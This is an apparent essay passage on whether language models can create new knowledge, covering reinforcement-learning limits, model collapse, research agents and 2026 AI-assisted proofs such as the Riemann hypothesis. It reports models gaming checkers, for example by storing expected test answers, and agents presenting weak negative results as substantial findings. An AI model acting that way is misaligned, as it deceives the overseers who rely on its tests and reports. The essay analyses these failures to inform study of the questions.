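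They then looked at problems that the original model had failed in 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. When they trained only on problems that the model had just failed eight times out of eight, pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the original model's. The model could still learn from these problems because their version of training penalises wrong solutions even when all eight are wrong. This result is the best evidence here that reinforcement learning alone can add ability, though it comes from models with only 7 billion weights.

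Cai and colleagues got a larger gain, 9.8 points on pass@256. In each round of training, they chose 20 problems near the limit of what the model could solve and showed it solutions from a stronger model before reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the score by half a point. Because the new solutions came from the stronger model, the gain supports Yue and colleagues' view of where new methods come from as much as it challenges their view of the limit.

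*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) offers an explanation for the losses. When training uses only a few attempts per problem, the model can settle on a wrong approach before it happens to produce a rare correct one. The paper's remedy preserves those rare solutions but does not add any that the original model lacked.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) makes the contrast between ability and reliability look less sharp. As with the 50-step calculation described earlier, a small gain in reliability on each step greatly improves the chance of completing a long solution. If practice on shorter problems raises a model's accuracy per step from 90 to 99 per cent, its chance of completing 100 steps correctly rises from about one in 38,000 to more than one in three. The model can then solve problems that were previously out of reach in practice, without having learned any new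 kind of step.

These experiments can't fully settle whether a solution was already in a model. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, it has a 77 per cent chance of failing all 256 attempts in a test, so researchers can easily conclude, wrongly, that it can't solve the problem. Conversely, Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random text would contain the right solution given an astronomical number of attempts. A program that makes random chess moves would also eventually play one of AlphaZero's winning games, but it would be odd to say that it could already play chess. A claim that an ability was "already there" therefore means little unless it includes the number of attempts allowed.

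A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), calls it unresolved whether reinforcement learning adds new behaviour to a model, and suggests that it may do so mainly on problems near the limit of what the model can already do. Whether models can go beyond publicly available knowledge doesn't depend on the answer. An open problem needs only one correct solution and a way to recognise it, so a model that finds the solution once in 1,000 attempts can still produce new knowledge if a checker can identify it.

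### When the checking is missing or poor

Without a checker, training on a model's own output can make later models worse. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained successive generations of language models on text from earlier ones. The models first lost the rarer parts of the original data and eventually wrote nonsense. The researchers called this model collapse.

The loss begins even if each model learns perfectly. Suppose one document in 100 mentions some fact, and a model that has learned this rate exactly writes 100 new documents. There is a 37 per cent chance that none of them mentions the fact. If none does, and the next model trains only on those documents, neither it nor its successors can learn the fact.

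Developers can keep the original data, however. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that the damage comes from replacing it. When they added each generation's output to the original data, the models did not collapse. A checker can also help by removing errors before they reach the next model, but it can't restore what a model no longer produces. The falling pass@256 scores are a milder example of this problem, which occurred even with a working checker.

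Models can also learn to satisfy the checker without doing what its designer wanted. A program that has to pass ten tests can simply store the ten expected answers. A mathematics checker that tests only the final answer will reward a lucky guess. Chen and colleagues think some of the early improvement in reinforcement learning comes from models learning to present answers in the form the checker accepts.

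When right answers are rare, a checker with even a small error rate can pass more wrong answers than right ones. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 is right and the checker wrongly passes 1 per cent of the others. It will pass about ten wrong answers for every right one, so training will mostly reward mistakes, including the kinds the checker is worst at detecting.

Many fields have no automatic checker. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that AlphaEvolve can't work on problems that require manual experiments. In open-ended research, researchers also have to decide what would count as an answer.

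Peer review is the usual substitute, but it is unreliable. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, twice had two committees assess the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. An AI developer could also submit many papers and report only the ones that were accepted.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used better-informed judges. Kirgis and Kapoor's team took the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, so the answers weren't on the web, and gave each one to an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for using the model, further credit for experiments and full access to the web. The researchers who wrote the two submissions then reviewed what the agents wrote.

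The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed directions similar to the authors' own, then tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as substantial findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. A repeat on one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

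The lack of a checker doesn't fully explain this failure, because the agents had AI reviewers that raised many of the objections human reviewers later made. Over dozens of rounds of revision, the AI reviewers never recommended accepting either paper. Such criticism helps only if the researcher can come up with a better idea. The agents needed a different approach, but they responded by adding caveats to their findings.

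Two papers are a very small sample, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models on a larger one. The human reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have favoured their own approach to the questions. But neither would explain why the AI reviewers also rejected the papers.

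## The mathematical proofs of 2026 as evidence

Mathematical proofs can be checked automatically, unlike the results of open-ended AI research. Between May and November 2026, language models helped settle the most famous problem in mathematics and several other famous ones.

### From May to October

On May 20, OpenAI announced that one of its models had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Understanding AI describes this as the first somewhat famous problem that a language model resolved.

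On September 8, OpenAI claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem is to determine whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's system constructed a flow that does. The fluid starts at rest, and a smooth outside force sets it moving. The Brighter Side of News' *Can AI solve a Millennium Prize problem?* explains that the fluid forms a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches along its axis, and that the core speeds up as it shrinks while the total energy stays finite.

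The outside force matters because the Clay Institute's wording allows one in a proof of breakdown, while a proof that flows always stay smooth must deal with fluids with no outside force. Howlett (2026) reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the result seems eligible for the prize only through a controversial loophole. OpenAI says it won't claim the money.

OpenAI first had nearly 100 agents spend about 50 hours on the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. It then put roughly 10,000 agents to work on the related Navier–Stokes problem, and they had a proof after 88 hours. Another model took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, the Navier–Stokes agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens.

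People were already close to a solution. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years working out how a force could make a fluid break down, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic were extending that work with several language models. OpenAI says it began work on September 1 after hearing rumours about Buckmaster and Alpöge, and it acknowledges that they were first to solve a version of the Euler problem. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents the Navier–Stokes proof as the product of its own system. But Shepherd's *Revisiting my master's thesis with AI* (2026) recounts that Buckmaster publicly questioned whether his and Alpöge's private sessions with OpenAI's Codex had informed the proof. If they did, some of its ideas came from unpublished human work, which would make the proof weaker evidence of what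 a model can do with public knowledge.

Mathematicians believe the proof is correct, but it has taught them little. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) quotes Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University on the 166-page manuscript: "The paper is not written for humans."

On October 6, OpenAI released hundreds of results at once. Internazionale's *L’ipotesi di Riemann e le ia per la matematica* (2026) counts 722 papers, while Understanding AI counts 706 significant results. The counts probably differ because a single result can take more than one paper. OpenAI also withdrew three papers because of an error, but that is too few to explain the gap. By early December, fewer than half of the papers had been formally verified.

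### What the Riemann hypothesis states

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger. About 25 per cent of the numbers up to 100 are prime, but only about 7.8 per cent of those up to a million. A formula called the logarithmic integral estimates how many primes there are below any number x. For a million it gives 78,628, which is 130 more than the true count of 78,498.

The Riemann hypothesis says, in effect, that this error always stays small. If the hypothesis is true, then for every x above 2,657 the error is less than:

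√x · ln x / 8π

At a million this limit is about 550. At a trillion it is about 1.1 million, which is tiny compared with the 37.6 billion primes below a trillion.

Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in terms of the zeta function:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

This sum makes sense only when s is large enough, but mathematicians can extend the function to nearly all complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. The hypothesis is that all these other zeros have a real part of 1/2. Each of these other zeros adds a wave to the error in the prime count, and the wave grows roughly like x^θ, where θ is the zero's real part. If every θ is 1/2, the error stays close to √x.

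Before 2026, mathematicians knew that every θ was between 0 and 1, but they couldn't rule out zeros arbitrarily close to 1. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is that all the zeros are at least some fixed distance from 1. OpenAI's October release included a proof of this, with a 199-page explanation. The full Riemann hypothesis implies this weaker one, so Alpöge's proof also proves it.

An online database contains more than 103 billion nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function, all with real part 1/2, according to *The Riemann Hypothesis and Prime Numbers* (2026). That was strong evidence for the Riemann hypothesis but not a proof. Mathematicians have reason to distrust numerical evidence. The logarithmic integral overestimates the number of primes up to x at every large x anyone has tested, yet J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that it underestimates that number infinitely often.

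### How Alpöge and Claude found the proof

Alpöge was unusually well prepared for this problem. He studied at Princeton under Manjul Bhargava, who won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. As a student he secretly planned to work on the hypothesis decades later, and he tried to learn every tool that might help. He used an internal version of Claude, and the timeline in his note runs from October 6 to November 16.

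The proof derives from Stepanov's method, which bounds the number of points by using a polynomial with a repeated zero at each one. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if each point is a zero repeated 20 times, there can be at most 50 points. The method checks for repeated zeros by differentiating, which is the step that fails for whole numbers.

In his note, Alpöge says that he had Claude and himself trying to combine two quite different ideas from a simplified setting, and that he guided Claude to the matching situation for whole numbers. The chain that replaced repeated zeros consists of theta lifts, which are transformations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift takes the place of one repetition. Claude suggested a chain of about √X lifts, where X is the upper limit of the range in which primes are being counted. Alpöge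 says that this was one of "tens" of such moments and that Claude "far outpaced" him towards the end.

A toy calculation shows why √X is a natural length. A longer chain makes the argument stronger but also costs more. Suppose that a chain of m links gave this inequality, where E is the error in the prime count:

m·E ≤ m² + X

Dividing by m gives E ≤ m + X/m. The right-hand side is smallest when m = √X, so E is at most 2√X. The real inequality is much more complicated, but its best chain length and the resulting limit on the error are also about √X.

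Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has since outlined the argument in 15 steps, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*. The argument connects the primes with elliptic curves and theta functions, and its central idea is a conflict between divisibility and size. A whole number divisible by 1,024 can't lie between 1 and 1,023, and the proof builds more elaborate objects that obey a similar rule. If the primes strayed too far from the estimate, these objects would be divisible by too much for their size.

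Alpöge's account is the main evidence about who did what, and he works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and floated on the stock market in the week of the announcement. He says the cynical reading of that timing is false. His employer doesn't affect whether the proof is correct, which anyone can check, but outsiders have no similar way to check how he and Claude divided the work. The note also gives reasons to believe him, because he is frank in it about his own ignorance. Parts of the timeline paraphrase a summary Claude wrote, and he warns that they might make no sense.

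Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, thinks Alpöge clearly played a central part in telling Claude which ideas to explore. He compares the pair to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse" (*The New York Times*, quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*). In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) doesn't know how much of Alpöge's success comes from skill with AI systems and how much from better models and more computing power, but he thinks it must be some of both.

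### Checking 17 million lines

Alpöge released only the Lean code, in 175,187 files, because he thought it would be inappropriate to post a huge, unreadable text. His note mentioned a version of more than 250,000 pages, and several news outlets reported it as fact. He later said the figure was a joke and apologised, according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*. He also admitted the Lean code was "full of garbage", though it compiled.

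Code can compile and still prove the wrong thing. An author could define a term in an unusual way, for example, or slip in an unproved assumption. The Lean and Mathlib communities therefore checked four things before they certified the proof on November 21. IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reproduces their statement, which the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed:

1. Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis, and experts had vetted it.
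2. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Two of those checkers come with their own formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran his own checks, one of which took 72 hours and 20 minutes. Rubinstein (2026) describes another set in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Both found that the five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Both used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to run the checks, but this is a small worry because the checkers are ordinary programs that other people have run too.

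Two of the five theorems are versions of the original hypothesis. The other three extend it to Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that help count primes of a particular kind, such as those that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. TecnoAndroid's *Ipotesi di Riemann dimostrata con Claude* notes that the proof doesn't cover some wider families. On November 29, the group Axiom Math announced an extension to one of these, but its code assumes three outside results that people still have to compare with the published theorems.

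On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines that proves the same five theorems. Six checkers accepted it. More than 99 per cent of the original code was therefore unnecessary, and its length is a poor measure of how much thought the proof needed.

Readable explanations lag behind the code. Rubinstein's 265-page guide reduces the Riemann hypothesis to 13 statements and leaves all of them unproved. Other people have produced accounts of 1,155 and 1,687 pages with extensive AI help, and nobody has fully reviewed them. On November 24, three mathematicians started a collaborative project on Terence Tao's blog to write a proof that people can follow. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) reports that Olga Holtz of Berkeley posted a six-page note on December 2 setting out the logical core. The note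 is far too short to replace the whole argument unless the published theorems it relies on contain nearly all of the proof.

The Clay Institute still lists the problem as unsolved. Its rules require publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance by mathematicians. According to International Business Times, the institute's president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules "were drawn up in a pre-AI era". The institute hasn't decided whether Alpöge could receive the prize.

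Another mathematician, Alessandro Masullo, had worked on the hypothesis for almost 12 years without AI. A few hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil posted Masullo's 940-page draft in *Hurried Announcement* (2026). Masullo's former supervisor, Brian Conrad of Stanford, considered it credible and without major gaps. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok* reports that on page 522 Masullo had left himself a note to state and prove the main theorems about the zeros. Persiflage is sceptical of the draft, but he also gives little weight to the AI-written objections, because ChatGPT often treats easily fixable errors as serious. Masullo says that the paper is unfit for submission, so for now it is an unfinished attempt at a second proof.

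### Whether the ideas were new

People had posed these problems long before a model solved them, and most mathematicians already believed the Riemann hypothesis, but the public record did not contain the proofs.

Hindustan Times (2026) asked three mathematicians whether the proof's ideas were new. Jonathan Keating of Oxford said that OpenAI's proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis uses many things "that people had toyed with" but had lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together. At first glance he thought Alpöge and Claude's proof had "completely different ingredients". James Maynard, also at Oxford, said it was too early to tell how much of the proof was a deep conceptual advance and how much used existing techniques. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped to verify the proof, said that they know it is correct but "just don't know what the proof is".

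So far there is more evidence that language models can combine known ideas than that they can invent new ones. After a preliminary look, Tao wrote that the proof seems to use the full power of modern work in two large areas of number theory. Another number theorist, Filippo Nuccio, joked that it contains everything the subject has produced in 50 years. Rubinstein has compiled a census of the published results that the code uses. All of that work was already public, but few people, Alpöge included, have mastered so many branches at once.

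An earlier result shows how much combining existing work can achieve. In August, Alpöge and a colleague, Furman, used Claude to raise the share of zeros proved to have real part 1/2 from about 41.6 per cent to 67.2 per cent. *Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function on the Critical Line* (Ye, 2026) then gave a new proof of the same kind of bound, based on older papers by Bombieri and by Murty and Zaharescu. Ye asks whether someone could have combined those papers 26 years before Claude. The new proof suggests that the pieces were available, much as Swanson's were for fish oil. But unlike the mathematicians who read those papers in 2000, Ye knew what result to aim for.

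In March, before the November proof, Tao told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that mathematicians were fairly sure the Riemann hypothesis would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas that nobody had connected. If the proof relies on such a connection, it recombines existing mathematics in a way that mathematicians had failed to find in 167 years. Alpöge's note describes at least one idea in the simplified setting as new, so the proof may need both a new type of mathematics and a new connection.

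### Why a proof is new knowledge if its axioms imply it

A sceptic could say that Claude added nothing, because the axioms already implied the hypothesis. In principle, a simple program could have found the proof by writing out every possible text in order of length and having Lean check each one.

That program would never have finished. If Lean used only 50 different characters and the 76,000-line version averaged 50 characters a line, the number of possible texts of that length would have about 6.5 million digits. The number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80 digits. Almost all those texts would be nonsense, and many of the rest would be proofs of something else or flawed arguments.

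Persiflage uses an analogy from another mathematician, Daniel Litt, who compares mathematics to a library that contains every possible book. In this analogy, Alpöge found a book with a proof in it and took it off the shelf. Persiflage later agreed with a critic that this wording makes Alpöge sound too passive, since finding the right book in a library that size is the achievement.

Hundreds of papers and books had explored what would follow if the Riemann hypothesis were true, and the certified proof turned many of those conditional results into theorems. Other people are already using the proof. *A consequence of the classical Lindelöf Hypothesis for the density of zeros* (Pintz, 2026) derives a result about a large class of related functions from a statement that the Riemann hypothesis implies, which would have been an assumption before November 20.

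However, knowing that a theorem is true is different from knowing why. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, reports a common feeling among mathematicians that proofs were only ever a proxy for human understanding. The proxy worked because a person who found a proof normally understood it. Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" of Alpöge to release a proof that he did not fully understand. Persiflage disagrees, arguing that people can now have a proof without understanding it and that throwing this one away would have helped nobody. He seems right about this, since five days after the release other people had the means to shorten and explain the proof. A correct proof is enough to show that a model can go beyond the public record, but it is only part of what people want from an advance in mathematics.

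### What forecasters expected

Hardly anyone expected the proof so soon. Understanding AI reports that Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, had told the Forecasting Research Institute there was a 10 per cent chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes Yudkowsky as saying that a week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a proof in 2035.

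The superforecasters' miss is weak evidence on its own, because one in ten events with a 10 per cent chance should happen. On the −log P scale that developers use in pretraining, their forecast gets a penalty of 3.3 bits, compared with 1 bit for a forecast of 50 per cent. Whether they were wrong also depends on what counts as solved, since the Clay Institute still lists the problem as open. Tao's date and the 2035 forecast are stronger evidence, because both were wrong by many years in the same direction. Forecasters can also be right about which problem comes next. Martin Hairer, another Fields medallist, told NPR that everyone had agreed Navier–Stokes would be the next Millennium problem to be solved.

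### Selection, cost and the checker

Companies announce their successes but rarely report how often they failed, so readers usually can't work out a success rate from the announcements. This selective reporting matters less for the Riemann hypothesis than for most problems. Yudkowsky points out that people had named it in advance as a test, whereas they could suspect that the famous problems solved earlier just happened to be easy for AI.

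OpenAI's September effort gives a partial picture of how much was attempted. The company tried its model on several open Millennium problems and other difficult questions, and announced a solution to only one of the Millennium problems at the time. Its agents wrote about 300 billion tokens in total, about 130 billion of them on Navier–Stokes, so more than half of the output went to other problems, including the preparatory work on Euler. OpenAI's October release is also hard to judge as a sample, because nobody outside the company knows how many problems the model failed to solve.

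The Navier–Stokes proof cost an estimated $6 million to $10 million, according to NPR reporting cited by Internazionale. A university mathematician couldn't repeat an effort of that size, so outsiders can't easily tell how much of the result came from a better model and how much from the amount of search.

Mathematics also suits these systems better than almost any other subject because Lean can check proofs by computer. Without that check, mathematicians would probably still be arguing about 17 million lines of bad code.

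Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist at Cambridge, said that the companies' pursuit of ever harder mathematical problems had perhaps ended, and that it wasn't clear what would follow. The companies say they will tackle disease next. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, replied that progress in areas with automatic evaluation does not carry over to tasks that need experiments in the real world, according to Infobae's *Un matemático de Anthropic usó Claude para demostrar la hipótesis de Riemann* (2026). The proofs can't settle that dispute. A model that can combine 50 years of number theory might also combine 50 years of biology, but no program can certify in a few days that a resulting drug works.

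## Whether language models can form new concepts

Alpöge and Claude knew from the start which statement they had to prove. Other discoveries begin without such a statement, because nobody yet has the ideas needed to write it. Some critics argue that these discoveries change the space of possible explanations, and that a language model can only search the space people have already described.

### Planck's quantum

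In the 1890s, physicists in Berlin measured how much radiation a hot, closed oven gives off at each frequency. In October 1900 Max Planck found a formula that fitted the measurements. Two months later he derived it from a strange assumption, that matter exchanges energy with radiation only in lumps of a fixed size:

E = hν

Here ν is the frequency of the radiation and h is a new constant of nature. The lumps became known as quanta.

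The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce distinguished three kinds of inference, and all of them appear in this story:

- **Deduction** works out what must follow from given assumptions. Classical physics lets energy take any value and gives every possible vibration of the radiation the same average energy, kT, where T is the temperature and k is a constant. There are more possible vibrations the higher the frequency, without end, so the oven should contain infinite energy.
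- **Induction** generalises from cases. Planck's October formula extended a pattern in the measurements to every frequency and temperature.
- **Abduction** invents a hypothesis that would explain the facts. If energy comes in lumps, Planck's formula is what one would expect.

If energy comes in lumps of size hν, the average energy of a vibration is hν / (e^(hν/kT) − 1). This is 95 per cent of the classical value when a lump is a tenth of kT. When a lump is ten times kT, a vibration rarely gets even one, and the average is about 1/2,200 of the classical value. High frequencies therefore contribute almost nothing, and the total energy is finite.

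The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden made a related distinction among three kinds of creativity in *The Creative Mind* (1990). Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas, as Swanson did with fish oil and Raynaud's disease. Exploratory creativity finds new things within accepted rules, as AlphaZero did in chess. Transformational creativity changes the rules themselves, as Planck did when he dropped the assumption that energy is continuous.

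Whether someone has explored a space of ideas or transformed it depends on how we define the space. A physicist who considers only theories with continuous energy will never find quantized energy by searching among them. But Litt's library of every possible book contains "E = hν", so Planck's discovery counts as exploration of that larger space. The distinction is still useful, because a discoverer needs some reason to look outside the familiar part of the library.

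### Einstein's falling observer

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *LLMs can't jump* (2026) that language models can't make this kind of move. He bases his argument on Einstein, who described discovery as a jump from experience to axioms, followed by deduction. In 1907 Einstein realised that a man falling from a roof would feel no gravity. Likewise, a physicist in a box accelerating through empty space would see every object she released drop to the floor at the same rate, as on Earth. Einstein concluded that, within a small region, gravity and acceleration are the same. This equivalence principle led him to general relativity in 1915.

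Zahavy argues that induction couldn't have produced the principle. Newton's theory fitted almost everything, so a system trained to reduce its prediction errors would have had almost nothing to correct. The one known anomaly was a slow drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet they called Vulcan. Deduction couldn't have produced it either, because deduction needs axioms to start from. Zahavy accepts that a modern model, given Einstein's physical assumptions, could plausibly derive the rest of the theory. He thinks Einstein reached the crucial assumption by imagining bodily sensations, which a model trained on text has never had. He proposes giving AI systems realistic simulated worlds where they can act, for example by cutting the cable of a lift.

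The premise about missing errors is weaker than it looks, because a theory can fit the data and still leave a coincidence unexplained. Experiments had shown to about one part in a billion that an object's weight is proportional to its resistance to being accelerated. Newton's theory gave no reason for this, but Einstein's idea did. Newton's gravity, which acts instantly at a distance, also conflicted with the newer theory of electromagnetic fields. Zahavy grants that an AI could find such a contradiction by searching the literature. The public record of 1907 therefore contained reasons to look for a new theory.

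Planck is a simple counterexample to the premise about the body. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026) points out that he didn't need to imagine any sensation. The paper also cites a reply to Zahavy, which notes that Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations by treating gravity as a force carried by a particle. Feynman already knew the answer, but his derivation shows that Einstein's route wasn't the only one. Zahavy limits his proposal to the physical sciences.

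He also divides Einstein's thought experiment into imagining an observation and explaining it, and accepts that the ARC-AGI test already measures the explaining. Each ARC-AGI puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to infer the rule. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) that the model scored 97.5 per cent on the original version of the test. So current models can infer a hidden rule from a handful of examples, at least when the rule involves simple ideas such as shape and symmetry. But Balani and Panda cite a 2025 benchmark by Sun and Saparov in which models explained simple invented worlds well and did much worse as the worlds became more complicated.

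### The cost of being wrong

Balani and Panda agree with Zahavy that something is missing, but they think it is a penalty for error. They propose that a system can generate a truly new axiom only if the physical cost of its computation, E, rises with its error, ε:

∂E/∂ε > 0

A language model with fixed weights uses no more electricity for a wrong answer than for a right one. According to one argument, nothing therefore forces the model to give up a failing rule, whereas Planck faced a theory that predicted infinite energy.

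This confuses the infinite energy that classical physics predicted in an oven with energy that Planck himself had to spend. He could have gone on using classical physics without spending an extra joule. He could reject the prediction because he knew that real ovens don't contain infinite energy, which a model can know as well. Balani and Panda acknowledge that they have no direct measurement of what Planck lost through the error.

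Their history is also doubtful. They write that Planck had no dataset to compress, but concede that his first formula already fitted the data. In *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) likewise class that formula with Kepler's laws, as an equation that fitted observations before anyone could explain it. New measurements at low frequencies unsettled Planck in 1900 because they contradicted a law he had defended. The name "ultraviolet catastrophe", for the infinite prediction at high frequencies, dates only from 1911.

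Balani and Panda also offer a theorem that the spread of a model's next-word probabilities depends only on its weights, its temperature setting and the prompt. They infer that this spread can't depend on whether the question goes beyond the training data. But a weather forecast also depends only on the forecaster's data and method, and a good forecaster is less certain on days that are harder to predict.

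The experiments Balani and Panda cite are more informative. A Llama model with 70 billion weights got every familiar physics task right but only 17 per cent of the unfamiliar ones. Its uncertainty was almost the same on both, so it was evidently a poor guide to which tasks the model would get wrong. However, the experiments tested only older models, each answering by itself. AlphaEvolve discards programs that score badly and spends more computation on new ones, so errors do have consequences for the system as a whole. Balani and Panda have not tested their main prediction, that a machine with a built-in penalty for error would form better hypotheses.

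### The abstraction barrier

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) list a broader version of this worry among possible obstacles to superintelligence. They call it the abstraction barrier and credit the idea to their colleague Alexander Lerchner. People developed concepts such as force and cause from experience over many generations, but a model gets them ready-made from human writing, so it may never learn to extract new ones from raw observations.

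They imagine a model trained on as much text as today's models, but where the text contains only what people knew before Newton. They think it highly improbable that this model could reason its way to general relativity without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism.

That seems right, but no person living before Newton could have done it either. People needed more than two centuries after Newton's *Principia* to do it, and they had to invent the missing concepts and build instruments to test them. A fair comparison would let the model write down its new concepts, train on them and ask for measurements. Researchers can try a limited version of this with vintage models, which they train only on text from before a chosen date.

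Lerchner's premise is stronger than the thought experiment. He holds that computation can't discover new basic concepts unless something that has experiences connects its symbols to the world. It is hard to see how an experiment could test whether experience is necessary. Experiments can test the weaker claim that networks use only the methods their sources used. Finzi and colleagues' hidden-cell experiment is evidence against that claim, because the models learned to solve a problem that the program that generated their data never solved. But they learned a procedure encoded in their weights, which is very different from a concept like force that people can name and use elsewhere.

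If the real obstacle is a lack of raw data, sensors and laboratories could remove it. Progress would then depend on how fast experiments can run, which Genewein and colleagues consider a serious limit. They leave open whether the barrier exists, and suggest that large groups of AI systems might outperform human organisations even if no single system could get past it.

### Old parts in new concepts

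Planck built the concept of the quantum largely from existing ideas. In 1877 Ludwig Boltzmann had divided energy into equal lumps so that he could count the ways of sharing it among molecules. He then let the lumps shrink to zero, as in calculus. Planck borrowed the counting method but kept the lumps at a finite size proportional to the frequency. In Boden's terms, he transformed physics by combining Boltzmann's method with the radiation formula and leaving out the step that shrank the lumps to zero.

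A discoverer doesn't need to understand a new idea correctly, either. Shalyt and colleagues cite James Clerk Maxwell, who developed his theory of electromagnetism with the help of imaginary mechanical vortices. Physicists later dropped the vortices and kept the equations. Planck at first regarded his quanta as a formal device. So if a model doesn't understand an idea the way physicists later will, that doesn't show it couldn't have produced the idea.

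Shalyt and colleagues suggest judging a discovery by whether it compresses more phenomena into a simpler and more powerful structure. This standard applies equally to people and machines. Suppose that recording the oven's radiation takes 1,000 bits at each of 50 temperatures, or 50,000 bits in all. If Planck's formula takes 300 bits to write down and leaves 200 bits of measurement error at each temperature, the total falls to 10,300 bits. The value of the quantum as a concept became clear later, when the same constant h helped explain how light knocks electrons out of metal and why atoms emit particular colours.

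We can use compression to judge a finished concept, but Zahavy objects that it is a poor guide during the search for one. Adding Vulcan to Newton's theory takes very few bits, while curved space-time makes the theory much more complicated before it makes anything simpler. Einstein's experience supports this objection. He spent years on false starts, and in 1913 he and his collaborator Marcel Grossmann mistakenly rejected equations that were nearly right.

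Shalyt and colleagues are themselves sceptical about current AI. They sort discoveries in physics into new solutions, new laws and new mathematical frameworks, and they know of no new framework discovered by AI. They think the harder part of finding one is judging which new ideas are worth years of work. Great physicists rarely write down how they do this, so models have little to learn it from. Training also pushes models towards the consensus, which a revolutionary idea has to contradict. They don't blame the absence of new frameworks on a lack of creativity. Anthropic's Claude Fable, for instance, found an opaque counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra, and people later explained it in geometric terms.

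Language models have not yet produced a new framework, but this is weak evidence that they can't, because people rarely produce one either. If physicists came up with a new framework every ten years on average, a machine as good as the whole profession would have an 82 per cent chance of producing none in two years. In mathematics, experts can't yet say whether the Riemann proof contains a new idea of this kind.

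### How often a guess should be right

A model that proposes new ideas will also propose false ones. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) try to estimate how many of each to expect. They start with Alan Turing and I. J. Good's method for estimating how much one hasn't seen.

Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 1,000 sightings, and 50 of them are of species she has seen only once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that her next sighting will be of a species new to her is 50/1,000, or 5 per cent. The reason is that if we removed one of her sightings at random, there would be exactly a 5 per cent chance that its species no longer appeared in her records.

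A monofact is a fact that appears exactly once in a language model's training data, like a species seen once. The monofact rate, μ, is the number of monofacts divided by the number of training documents, N, assuming each document contains one fact. It estimates the chance that the next true fact will be one the model hasn't seen.

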